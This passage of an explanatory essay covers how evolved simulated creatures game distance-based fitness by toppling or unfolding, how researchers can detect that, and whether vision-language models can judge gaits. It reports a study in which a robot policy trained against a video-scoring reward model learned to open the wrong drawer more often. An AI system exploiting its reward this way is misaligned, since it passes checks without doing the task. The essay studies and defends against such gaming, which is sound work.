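Slightly changing a creature's starting pose or speed shows whether its gait can recover. McGeer found that his machine could recover. He calculated that on a 2.5 percent slope, a disturbance to its speed would shrink by 30 percent with each step, leaving about 17 percent after five steps. A movement that depends on one exact lean or push does not recover this way.

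Larger changes to the starting pose test whether the creature needs its original height or shape. A column that starts on its side scores nothing, and so does the unfolding body if it starts unfolded. The creature's own final posture is a useful starting point, because a creature that fell has already lost its height by then. Restarting the ball at rest also removes the speed left over from its push. But many good walkers can't get up from the floor, so a low score from a lying position is weaker evidence of a fall than a low score after a slight tilt.

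A plot of score against body height can help tell a fall from locomotion. A uniform body that topples scores a distance of half its height, so winners that lie along the line for half of body height probably earned their scores by toppling. Top-heavy bodies that topple would lie near a line twice as steep, and bodies that also somersault once would lie near a line three times as steep as the first.

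Walkers also tend to go faster as they get taller, but if the design stays the same, their speed rises less steeply with height than a toppling rod's score. McGeer's machine had legs about half a meter long, and its speed scales with the square root of leg length. Doubling the length of its legs would raise its speed on the same slope by 41 percent, to about 0.65 meters per second, while doubling the height of a toppling rod would double its score. Evolved winners vary in much more than size, so this check needs many of them and can only raise a suspicion about any single creature. It also misses creatures that unfold along the floor, unless the researcher plots their full length too.

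Winners can be rescored under a second measure, which takes almost no computation if the program has saved the positions of every part. One such measure is the distance moved by the least-moved part. Taylor and Massey tried it as a fitness function, but it works better as a check on winners, because by then it doesn't matter that it gives early crawlers no partial credit. The unfolding body's score drops from 2 meters to zero, while a crawler that moves its whole body keeps nearly all of its score.

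The same trick must not score well on both measures. Comparing the maximum height of a jumper's center of mass with its average height would be pointless, because a motionless tower scores well on both. Even with a well-chosen pair, some tricks still score well on both, such as a topple followed by a somersault, which moves every part of the body.

**Watching the winners** can reveal a trick that nobody thought to measure, which none of the numerical checks can do. Krčah's tenfold scores looked like excellent jumps until he watched the creatures. But a viewer can easily miss a small contribution from falling, such as the first half meter a walker gains by lurching forward. Viewers also read purpose into what they see, so they could mistake a lucky tumble for effort. Hayles observed that audiences for Sims's film cheered the winners and attributed motives and strategies to the creatures, even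 when they knew they were watching computer programs.

### How well can people judge movement?

*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) draws on vision research in which viewers could recognize a person walking from only points of light at the joints, and were sensitive to small deviations from the normal pattern. Evolved creatures may have five legs or none, so this skill may not fully carry over to them, but telling a fall from a crawl should be much easier than judging a human gait.

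In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to rate 1,000 five-second clips of humans and humanoid robots. Every movement was shown on the same plain body model, so raters couldn't identify a robot by its appearance. On a scale from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human), walking averaged 2.61 for real robots and 3.92 for people. The gap was widest for jumping, where robots averaged 1.20 and people 4.43. These averages leave out five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the rest.

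The ratings measured how human a movement looked, so they are the wrong test for evolved creatures. A rolling creature could get a zero and still be an excellent mover. The time the ratings took is more useful. The 30,000 ratings, at about a minute each, took more than 500 hours. A run of 300 creatures over 100 generations has the same number of trials. Sims was probably right that rating every one would take too much patience, but watching only the best creature from each generation would take less than two hours.

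### Can AI models do the watching?

Vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, could in principle assess every trial. *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such models' ratings of computer-generated human movement with those of experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on broad criteria but only 0.10 on individual body parts. The models would therefore probably be more reliable at judging whether a creature walked or toppled than whether its back leg pushed or dragged.

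Experts can have trouble telling which body part is moving too. Cao and colleagues gave three experts 150 questions from an older test of motion understanding, and only 34 percent of the questions were answered correctly by all three. On the questions about body parts, the experts' average score was 37 percent. Part of the problem was ambiguous wording, such as listing a hand and an arm as different answers.

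Other results are mixed. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), people and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro rated videos of four-legged robots made by three methods. Gemini's ranking of the methods matched the people's on naturalness, consistency of the robot's body and how well the action matched the instructions. That is encouraging, but a judge can rank three averages correctly and still misjudge many individual videos. *RoboWorM* (2026) found that current models struggled to assess robot videos for physics and for consistency across camera views.

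A vision language model may be better at telling a fall from locomotion if it is given the scoring rule. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), the model gets a video of a simulated body with muscles, a description of the task, and the terms of the reward with their weights. It then produces a critique of the movement, which a language model uses to revise the reward. For a walking test, a model given the information that the score is based on the center of mass could check specifically for toppling and unfolding.

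Models can also write numerical checks instead of giving a verdict. *Video2STL* (2026) used GPT-5.6 to write 11 rules for locomotion from a video of a dog running on a treadmill, covering features such as foot contact and a steady trunk. The rule closest to testing whether a gait repeats required periodic leg motion, but the researchers didn't implement it because their reward code couldn't measure it. They tried the other ten on 50 recordings of a robot controller that already trotted well, and only four held almost all the time. The other six would have lowered the score of a good trot, so rules like these need testing on known gaits as well as known falls.

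Using a model's judgment as the fitness function creates a new measurement that can be exploited. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. The success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but the share of trials in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14 to 25 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the task instead, success rose by about 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 24 percent.

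Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring 0.85 at telling successes from failures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it scored only 0.54 when the failures were limited to opening the wrong drawer. The overall score was high because the arm made little progress in most failures, which made them easy to spot. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it earned more reward than those failures and became more common with training.

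A fall can also win in the first generations of an evolutionary run, because most creatures barely move and the fall only has to look better than that. A judge could assess most of a random sample of these creatures correctly without being able to recognize a fall. Researchers would need to test the judge on known falls and real gaits that cover similar distances, and check the winners with at least one measure that isn't used for selection.
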